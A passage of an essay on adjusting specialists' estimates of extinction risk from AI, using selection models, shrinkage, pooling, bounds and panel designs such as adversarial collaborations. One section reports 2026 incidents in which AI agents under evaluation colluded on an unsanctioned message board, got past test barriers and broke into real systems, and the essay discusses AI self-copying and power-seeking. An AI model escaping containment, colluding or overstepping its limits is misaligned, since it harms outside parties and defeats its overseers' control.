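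We can't tell from this whether selection, motive or an honest mistake caused the experts' overestimate. Lugar chose people whose opinions he respected, and he had helped to create the main US programme for securing and destroying former Soviet weapons. None of the experts thought their country was spending too much on preventing proliferation, and 79% thought it was spending too little. But nobody asked generalist forecasters the same questions in 2005, and they might have overestimated proliferation just as badly.

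Action against proliferation may also have made the forecasts wrong. If warnings like these led governments to guard nuclear material better and put pressure on countries that wanted weapons, the estimates could have been reasonable when the experts made them. This defence is only partly convincing, because the experts knew such efforts were under way and should have allowed for them.

### Warnings and the break-ins of 2026

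Some recent incidents also resemble earlier warnings about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

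These incidents confirm part of the argument Gates put to AI researchers in 2022, that capable systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended. They also show that agents can get past the barriers around a test and cooperate in ways nobody authorised. Researchers who had expected testing to catch failures before release were half right, since the tests revealed the failures but also harmed outsiders.

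The incidents do not confirm the more specific prediction that AI systems will try to preserve themselves and gain control, which 51% of respondents in Field's survey expected of sufficiently advanced AI. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases and judged that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. A system that does damage while pursuing a high score is dangerous, but it may be easier to correct than one that resists correction.

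The incidents should therefore raise estimates of extinction risk by less than their drama suggests. If break-ins like these were twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes extinction as in one where it doesn't, someone who started at 1% should move to about 2%. Any particular ratio is hard to defend because most earlier warnings came without dates or probabilities. People can now pick out the warnings that came true and forget the others, which is itself a selection effect.

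## Adjusting a specialist's estimate

An outsider usually can't tell how much of a specialist's estimate comes from selection, motive or knowledge, but may still need to use the number. The outsider can adjust it in four simple ways: subtract an assumed bias, move the estimate towards a prior average, average it with another group's estimate, or calculate how much the opinions of people who weren't surveyed could change it. The example for all four is the AI specialists' median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, which has base-10 log-odds of −1.51. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% has log-odds of −2.42.

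### Subtracting the shift at entry

If beliefs have a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds, one person in a thousand enters the field, and the correlation between belief and entry is 0.3, the entry model gives a shift of about one unit. Subtracting that from the specialist's estimate of −1.51 gives −2.51, or a probability of 0.31%.

This result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured. So although it is close to the superforecasters' median, it doesn't establish that selection explains why the two groups disagree.

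| Correlation between belief and entry | Factor removed from the odds | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.06% |

A correlation of 0.27 would reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38% exactly. A twofold gap in the odds would require a correlation of 0.09, and a hundredfold gap, like the one on engineered pathogens, would require 0.59. Selection could explain the whole difference between the groups, but a good fit is very weak evidence that it does, because some believable correlation fits almost any gap in the tournament.

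Subtraction also recovers the typical opinion of informed people, which may be wrong. In the earlier example where a tenth of the population knew an important fact, removing the whole shift would lower the specialists' estimate from 18% to 1.2%, although the full evidence supported 9%. If knowledge helped bring people into the field, the correction removes the effect of that knowledge as well as the error.

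### Shrinkage towards a prior

Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate towards the average of similar quantities. Smith and Winkler proposed corrections of this kind in *The optimizer’s curse* and described them as "disciplined skepticism". Their method, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, needs a prior distribution for the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

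prior mean + [*T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)] × (estimate − prior mean).

Here *T* is the standard deviation of the true values, and *E* is the standard deviation of the errors. All quantities are in log-odds. The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the estimate. If *E* is zero, the weight is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If *E* equals *T*, the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean.

Suppose *T* is 1 and the outsider thinks a typical proposed threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this century, so the prior mean is −4. The estimate of 3% is 2.49 units above the prior mean. With a small error of *E* = 0.5, the weight is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the adjusted log-odds are −4 + 0.8 × 2.49 = −2.01, or about 1%. With a large error of *E* = 2, the weight is 0.2, and the adjusted probability falls to 0.03%. The next table repeats the calculation for two other priors.

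| Prior mean | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.18% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.39% | 0.02% | 0.0008% |

The highest and lowest priors differ by a factor of 10,000. The adjusted estimates they produce differ by a factor of about six when the errors are small and about 1,600 when the errors are large, so with large errors the result depends mostly on the prior. With the inputs from titotal's simulation, the specialist's 3% becomes about 1 in 2 million, and almost any other estimate would give nearly the same result.

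Shrinkage works well where people can measure the inputs. A company that has run thousands of online experiments knows how large the effect of a new design usually is, and can shrink a surprising result toward that size. No one has a list of past extinction risks with their true probabilities, so the outsider has to choose a prior using the same kind of judgement that made the specialist's estimate doubtful.

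The size of the error is also hard to choose. The AI specialists' estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If their errors were independent, the median of about 30 specialists would have an error of only 0.3, and with a prior of 1 in 10,000 the adjusted estimate would be about 2%. But selection gives specialists shared errors, which don't cancel out in the median or widen the spread of their estimates. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every estimate in a group is ten times too high, shrinkage reduces this bias only because it pulls all estimates down, whether or not they were too high.

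### Pooling the two groups

An outsider who trusts both groups equally can average their estimates. The average of −1.51 and −2.42 is −1.96, which gives a probability of 1.1%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 1.7%. Both answers depend on how much weight the outsider gives the specialists.

| Weight on specialists | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
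| 75% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 0.64% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.47% | 0.64% |

Weighting the two groups equally means judging them equally reliable. The specialists' better forecasts of AI's progress are a reason to give them more weight, although those forecasts provide little evidence about the danger. Concern about selection bias is a reason to give them less. Raising their weight from 25% to 75% nearly triples the log-odds average, a bigger change than switching from one kind of average to the other.

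*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, objects to averaging log-odds at all. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, and the three averages add up to only about 97%. Commenters replied that the three averages could be scaled up to total 100%. The author answered that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

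The second objection matters more for extinction. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one careless source can pull the average probability arbitrarily close to zero. If one person says 10% and another says one in a trillion, averaging their log-odds gives about 1 in 3 million, while averaging their probabilities gives 5%. With log-odds, a single answer of zero would make the resulting probability zero, regardless of the other answers. Some superforecasters gave extraordinarily low numbers for extinction from AI, so it is safer to take each group's median first and then average the medians.

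On the other side, a commenter pointed out that averaging probabilities lets a careless high answer dominate. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter simulated experts who watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more. Commenters reported that it also did better on Metaculus questions, but those questions had known answers, and presumably few were about risks as small or as contested as extinction.

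The choice should depend on why the groups differ. If the outsider thinks one group is right but has no idea which, the correct probability is the plain average, 1.7%. If both groups are guessing at the same quantity, with errors symmetrical in log-odds, 1.1% is the better central estimate.

Both averages must fall between the two groups' estimates, but the right answer might not. If both groups had started at odds of 1 to 10,000 and then found entirely separate evidence, the specialists' evidence would have multiplied the odds by about 309 and the superforecasters' by about 38. Someone with both sets of evidence should multiply the starting odds by both factors, which gives a probability of 54%. In reality, the groups read much of the same material and argued with each other for months, so their evidence overlaps heavily. Even so, a low estimate can be evidence for a danger if the forecaster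 started with an even lower one.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the people nobody asked

Economists have a more cautious method for surveys with missing answers. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, calculate the highest and lowest values that the missing answers could produce. In one of their examples, a survey had employment data for 5,556 of the 6,812 people in its sample, and 78% of those with data had jobs. The rate for the whole sample was therefore between 64%, if none of the missing people had jobs, and 82%, if all of them did. The uncertainty from random sampling was far smaller than this range, so interviewing more people at the same response rate would hardly have reduced the total uncertainty.

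The same method works for the average probability that informed people would give. If *q* is the share who answered and *x* is their average, the others' average must be between 0 and 1, so the average for everyone is between *qx* and *qx* + (1 − *q*). The distance between these limits is 1 − *q*, the share who didn't answer. The table uses 3% for *x*.

| Share of informed people who answered | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
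|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 51.5% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 90.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% | 99.9% |

If specialists are one in a thousand of the people who know enough to judge, we can learn almost nothing from their answers about what the rest think. In the large AI Impacts survey of 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only 15% of the people invited replied, so the share among everyone invited could be anything from 9% to 94%. This range also describes only opinion, and informed opinion as a whole may be mistaken about the danger.

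Statisticians used bounds of this kind in 1954 to assess the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. One of them, William Cochran, later decided that such cautious methods gave ranges too wide to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, thinks that researchers should accept a wide range if that is all their data support. His proposed "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Most of his work is on the cases between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number.

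If worried researchers were between half and twice as likely as the others to reply to the AI Impacts survey, the range of 9% to 94% narrows to between 41% and 73%. Many people would accept that assumption for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk.

An outsider adjusting the specialists' 3% might begin by assuming that other informed people are, on average, no more worried than specialists. That lowers the upper limit from 99.9% to 3%. Even this modest assumption could be wrong, since the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave higher medians than the specialists, although for a broader set of outcomes. If the outsider also accepts the entry model with a correlation between 0 and 0.5, the typical informed estimate is between 0.06% and 3%. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 gives 0.31% to 1.4%. Fixing the correlation at 0.3 gives 0.31%, the same answer as the subtraction, so that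 answer seems to depend on a long series of assumptions.

A range can still guide a decision. Manski favours a rule called minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. Suppose a safety programme would break even at a risk of 1%, and its value rises in proportion to the risk. If the risk is 3%, the programme is worth three times its cost, so rejecting it forgoes a net gain of twice the cost. If the risk is 0.38%, funding it wastes 62% of the cost. Rejecting it is the worse mistake, so the rule supports funding. With these two possible risks, the rule supports funding any programme that would break even at a risk below 1.7%, the average of the two.

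### Errors in applying a discount

An outsider can easily count one reason for doubt twice. They might cut the specialists' odds tenfold because the specialists selected themselves, which gives 0.31%. They might then decide that self-selected people make large errors, set *E* to 1 and shrink the result towards a prior of 1 in 10,000. This lowers the estimate to 0.06%, whereas shrinkage alone would give 0.18%. Using both corrections is reasonable if the cut removes the average bias and *E* covers only the remaining error, including doubt about the size of the bias. Averaging the corrected figure with the superforecasters' estimate can also repeat a discount, if the outsider chose the size of the cut to match that estimate.

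Selection and motive are separate causes, so each may deserve its own discount. But a comparison between specialists and other people measures the combined effect of all the differences between them. If the outsider bases a discount on the gap in the tournament, that discount already includes any effect of motive.

People also tend to correct only the group they doubt. Correcting the superforecasters' 0.38% for the loss of their most worried tenth, as in the earlier example, would raise it to about 0.6%. If an outsider made this correction and also cut the specialists' odds tenfold, the specialists' figure would be about half the superforecasters'. Specialists are unlikely to be the less worried group, which suggests that at least one of the corrections is too large. The outsider could not have noticed this after correcting only one group.

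Some specialists discount their own estimates before publishing them. Suppose a specialist finds the arguments strong enough to justify 20%, but publishes 5% because many able people disagree. An outsider who then divides the odds by ten gets 0.5%, whereas the same cut to the original 20% would give 2.4%. The AI specialists' 3% may also include some of this discount, since their median was 6% before they argued with the superforecasters. It helps to ask specialists for two numbers, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that accounts for other people's opinions.

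A guessed discount can also be mistaken for a measurement, especially after it has been used in a calculation reported to several decimal places. Accounting for uncertainty in the discount can change the answer substantially. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely that the specialists' odds are correct, ten times too high or a hundred times too high. The corrected probabilities are 3%, 0.31% and 0.03%. Expected loss depends on their average, which is 1.1%. Treating the tenfold discount as certain would give 0.31% and understate the expected loss by a factor of more than three.

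### If specialists expect a discount

Applying a fixed discount to every specialist's estimate penalises the honest ones, because others can inflate their estimates to offset it. If listeners divide the odds by ten, a specialist who wants them to believe 3% can say 24%. If listeners notice and start dividing by a hundred, the specialist must say 76%. A colleague who honestly says 3% leaves listeners believing 0.3% or less.

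*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a similar situation, in which an informed sender wants the listener to believe a high number but is partly deterred from lying by drawbacks such as guilt or the risk of exposure. Senders in this model nearly always exaggerate, and some who know different things make the same highest claims, so the listener can't tell them apart. If specialists behaved like this, a discount might correct moderate claims fairly well but fail on the most alarming ones, since people with quite different private beliefs could all predict "near-certain doom".

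An experiment with jars of coins shows how a warning can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published it as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more if their estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimate was too high.

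Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested values $0.82 above their own private estimates on average. Those who gained from high answers exaggerated by $3.32 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and by $7.10 when they did. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect estimators to discount their advice and want to make up for it, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

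The estimators responded to the warning, but not enough. The advice rose by $4.00 on average when estimators knew about the incentive, while the typical distance between the advice and their own answers grew by only about $2.50. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. People generally undervalued the jars, which complicates the result because exaggerated advice was sometimes more accurate. Cain ran a second experiment on house prices, which people estimated more accurately, and found similar effects on what advisers and estimators earned.

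Outsiders may also find it hard to discount a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low, then gave their own estimates of this and similar quantities. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An outsider can reduce this problem by writing down a prior and the size of any discount before looking at the specialist's estimate.

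These results may not apply to risk specialists, who are seldom paid more when a listener is more alarmed. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest reminds advisers of the norms around them, which can reduce bias where they think clients should come first and increase it where they think self-interest is normal. A specialist who cares about accuracy might likewise take more care when someone raises selection bias. If a specialist understates the risk to avoid standing out from colleagues, discounting the estimate for exaggeration will make the error worse.

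Exaggeration also has less effect on a group's median than on a single public estimate. If one specialist out of 31 raises an answer from 5% to 90%, a median of 3% does not change. It would change if most of the group did the same, but a sudden jump in so many answers would be easy to notice.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows a range, so readers can see which assumptions they are relying on. The table does something similar for the four corrections.

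| Correction to the specialists' 3% | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a tenfold entry shift | 0.31% | The entry model holds with a correlation of 0.3, and typical informed opinion is right |
| Subtract a shift of between 2.2 and 48 times | 0.06% to 1.4% | The same, with a correlation between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Shrink, with small errors (*E* = 0.5) | 1.0% | A prior of 1 in 10,000, *T* = 1, and errors that average zero |
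| Shrink, with large errors (*E* = 2) | 0.03% | The same, but the prior now counts for four times as much as the estimate |
| Average the log-odds with the superforecasters' | 1.1% | Both groups are equally reliable, with errors that are symmetrical in log-odds |
| The same, with weights of 25% to 75% on specialists | 0.64% to 1.8% | Neither group is more than three times as reliable as the other |
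| Bound the average informed opinion | 0.003% to 99.9% | Specialists are one in a thousand of the informed, and the others could believe anything |
| Bound it with one added assumption | 0.003% to 3% | Other informed people are no more worried on average than specialists |

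## Designing panels that are less exposed to selection

The organiser of a new panel can prevent some distortions that nobody can reliably remove from a finished estimate. The relevant choices are whom to recruit, what the panellists study, how they exchange views, and what they are paid for.

### Paying outsiders to study the whole case

The most direct remedy for selection at entry is to choose people at random from a group of able people who have never worked on the risk, and pay them to study it. This removes the shift at entry because people's beliefs don't affect who joins. The panel can be small. If the log-odds (base 10) that informed people would give have a standard deviation of 1, the average for 25 randomly chosen people will typically be about 0.2 from the average for the whole group, a factor of 1.6 in the odds. A much larger group of self-selected specialists would still share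 a bias. If each of the 25 people studied for 80 hours, the total would be about one working year for one person.

Payment also reduces dropout. Someone who rejects the second step of a five-step argument has a reason to hear the other three, and the organiser can record an opinion on every step. But people can still decline the invitation, and those who find the subject absurd may decline most often. Organisers could help by not mentioning the danger in the invitation, as AI Impacts did in its survey, and by publishing how many people declined.

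The forecasting company Good Judgment ran a similar exercise on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had argued in six steps that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Superforecasters reviewed the report and estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

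| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Making these systems safe is much harder than making them attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and do very great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

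The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% against 25%). Their medians for all six steps multiply to 0.2%, although their own overall estimate was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. An advocate who assumed that sceptics just doubt AI's progress would have been answering the wrong objection. The sixth step is also largely a moral judgement, on which forecasting skill gives nobody special authority.

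Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The reviewers' written arguments had not moved him much, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project.

Recruiting outsiders does not correct the imbalance in the existing arguments, so a fair-minded recruit may still read a strong case and weak replies to it. Recruits also depend on the organiser for their pay and reading material, and may adopt the organiser's views.

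### Weighting people by their accuracy

Organisers can also give more weight to people who do well on test questions. In the best-known method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert answers perhaps 20 questions whose answers the organiser knows but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. A calibration score measures how easily chance could explain the expert's misses if the ranges were sound. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off such as 0.05.

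Suppose three experts take the test, and the true values fall above their median estimates as often as below them. They then estimate the probability of some catastrophe.

| Expert | Answers outside the 90% range, of 20 | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 83% | 0.5% |
| B | 6 | 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 2% |
| C | 10 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0 | 10% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 4.2%, and the weighted average is 0.8%. If A and C had swapped estimates, the weighted average would have been 8.6%, so the method doesn't inherently favour low numbers. It penalises overconfidence, including when motivated reasoning is the cause, as long as the same fault appears in the test answers.

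Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to existential risk, because a specialist can be careful about next year's data and biased about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range estimates of risk, so weighting those estimates by accuracy would probably have changed the average very little. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, point out that the average question in one large forecasting competition was open for only 214 days. They also cite a longer test in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over the first two years.

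Cooke's method also can't correct for who is on the panel. If everyone joined because they were worried about the risk, giving the best-calibrated members more weight still produces an estimate drawn only from worried people.

### Exchanging reasons without names

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, at first for questions about nuclear war. Panel members give estimates and reasons privately. A facilitator then circulates a summary without names, and members may revise their estimates. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the median and the spread of the final estimates.

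Anonymity protects people who would otherwise defer to a famous colleague or fear for their reputations, like the infectious disease experts who would not let David Manheim quote them. It also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But panel members can still see the group's median and move towards it just because it is the median.

Suppose a panel's first estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 3%. If everyone moves halfway towards the median in log-odds in each of three further rounds, the range shrinks to between 2% and 4%. The panel looks almost unanimous, but nobody has learned anything about the risk, and any bias in the original median remains. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round estimates as well as the final ones, and ask panellists who changed their estimates which argument persuaded them.

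### Paying people to predict one another

Forecasters also need a reason to work hard on questions that no one can settle for decades, and anonymity doesn't give them one. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, tries to provide it by paying forecasters to match the median forecast of another skilled group. If they expect that group to study the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

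*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group was rewarded for accuracy, another for matching superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had a bonus that depended only on a lottery. Measured against the lottery group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower in the accuracy group, 0.52 lower in the reciprocal scoring group, and 0.34 lower in the lottery group itself. On a measure that also covered the ranges people gave, rewarding accuracy directly did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

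This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions. It is less clear whether it improves forecasts for 2100, because it rewards agreement. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize only if they all name the same death toll from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three settle on any one of these answers, none of them gains by switching alone. Careful work becomes the only stable strategy if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do it, and that careful forecasters will reach the same answer.

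The conflict between honesty and reward appears when a forecaster thinks that the other group is wrong. In the paper's model, forecasters care both about the truth and about matching the group. If these two aims have weights *u* and *v*, the best answer to give is

(*u* × own belief + *v* × expected group answer) / (*u* + *v*).

Suppose a specialist believes the risk is 3% and expects the other group to say 0.38%. If matching that group counts three times as much towards the score as being right, the specialist should report 0.64%, the weighted average in log-odds. A sceptic facing a group of alarmed specialists would have the same incentive to report a higher estimate. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong forecasting records are seldom badly biased, so forecasters have little reason to expect a biased answer. But those records come from questions with known answers, and the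 worry about selection is that a whole group may share a bias on questions without them.

The method can also penalise forecasters for using private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article. If each of the 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it is 61%, and the forecaster does better to ignore it. This is a serious fault if specialists' high estimates rest on knowledge that few others have.

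In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) treat agreement as an imperfect substitute for accuracy. They propose asking each person two questions, one about the event and one about the other team's forecast. The organiser can then base payment on the second answer and still see what each person predicts for the event.

### Eight weeks with the other side

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and asks them to identify evidence that would settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The worried group also had 11 members, mostly AI safety researchers, and the organisers expected their estimates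 to be above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the members of the worried group.

The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the opposing view. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

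The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians, expressed as odds, fell from about 330 to 210, which closed only 8% of the gap in log-odds. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates did not overlap. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so little of the small change in the medians can have come from the debate.

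Rosenberg and colleagues examined several explanations for the gap. Misunderstanding seems unlikely, because each side could summarise the other's views well. Expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might change people's minds by 2030, and collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

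Arithmetic partly explains why expected changes are small. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%. The sceptics saw only about a 1% chance of a finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being switched off, but Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The break-ins of July 2026 come close to this, but they do not by themselves show that a system can do both.

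The groups disagreed more about what would happen later this century. Both were confident that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics thought that AI's physical abilities would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that killing everyone would be very difficult.

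The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns do not add up exactly. Over a thousand years, the groups nearly agree. Much of the difference between 20% and 0.12% lies in the date and in how complete a disaster has to be to count, so an outsider who saw only those two figures would wrongly think that one side feared AI and the other did not.

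Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Members of both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers changed theirs. They may take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but a group that reasons this way can keep a shared mistake for a long time.

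An adversarial collaboration has participants hear the whole case, which counters the selection that occurs when some people stop listening early, but it does not counter selection at entry, because the organisers chose people for their extreme views. The sceptics' failure to change their views is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they had already spent months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. A panel of people who had not yet formed an opinion would better test how persuasive the arguments are.

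Small changes are common in other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs and 24% reported none, while 41% said it was complicated. The AI estimates are also more than three years old, and participants who wanted to see dangerous behaviour before worrying have since had much more to look at.

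### Prizes for disagreement

If too few people work on objections to claims about a risk, a funder can pay more people to do so. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. Entrants had to address either the chance of human-level AI by 2043 or, if such AI arrived by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges were Open Philanthropy's own employees, whose estimates for the second question ranged from about 5% to 50%.

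In its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to reward conclusions it did not share. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. One $50,000 prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another went to a critique of a well-known argument that AI could suddenly escape control. A third winner argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default.

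It is less clear that the essays changed Open Philanthropy's views. When a commenter on the announcement asked how much less worried it had become, Schukraft replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that the organisers had been looking for the best challenges to those views. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from finding out whether the views are right. Judges who start at 5% or more will tend to find a moderate objection more persuasive than an argument for one in 10,000, because accepting the latter would mean cutting their estimate by a factor of at least 500. Entrants who want to win therefore have a reason to limit their disagreement to what the judges are likely to accept.

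Prizes also pay for little work. The money came to about $1,700 per entry, and writers could not count on receiving any of it. The total was about a thousandth of what Open Philanthropy had given to work on AI risk by the end of 2021. A contest can bring out objections that people have already partly developed, but someone who needed several years to find a better objection would need a salary.

Open Philanthropy has rewarded longer work that challenged its position. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 award for the 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later research. A funder can therefore support researchers whose results challenge its views, although they may still hesitate to press a conclusion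 that could lose them their next grant.

Paying sceptics for a fixed term of several years, whatever they conclude, would weaken the pressure on them to reach a particular answer. In a prize competition, judges from outside the funder's circle, including some with very low risk estimates, would make it worthwhile for entrants to argue for such estimates. The funder could also publish the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the entries, so that outsiders could see whether dissenting entries had any effect.

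## Whether the concerns can be dismissed

However well someone designs a panel, most published warnings come from people who chose to study the danger. Some outsiders conclude that they can ignore those warnings altogether. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Specialists would call a risk serious whether or not it was.
2. Their warnings are therefore no evidence that it is serious.
3. There is no other good reason to think it serious.
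4. The risk is therefore small, and everyone else can ignore it.

Specialists do not always call a risk serious, so the criticism that they do is wrong if taken literally. In the 2022 tournament, they gave extinction from natural causes the same tiny probability as the superforecasters, though few of them worked on natural hazards. A quarter of the AI specialists put extinction from AI at 0.25% or less. A more careful critic would say that specialists call a risk serious too readily. If so, their warnings still count as weak evidence.

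### Undercutting evidence and the genetic fallacy

Even if the warnings were worthless, that would not show that the risk is small. Suppose a table looks red to someone who then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, points out that the table may still be red, although nobody can tell by looking. The lamp is undercutting evidence, which removes a reason for a belief. A receipt for white paint would be rebutting evidence, which is a reason to think the belief false. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists both among the main types of defeater, the philosophical term for information that counts against holding a belief.

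Selection and motive can undermine specialists' testimony about a risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is low. Someone who put a risk at 1% before hearing from specialists, and at 20% afterwards, should return to 1% on learning that the testimony was worthless, but has no reason to go lower. Whether it is then reasonable to ignore the risk depends on what there was reason to believe without the specialists. A person who started at one in a million may well be right to ignore it, but only because of that starting estimate, which the specialists' bias does not support.

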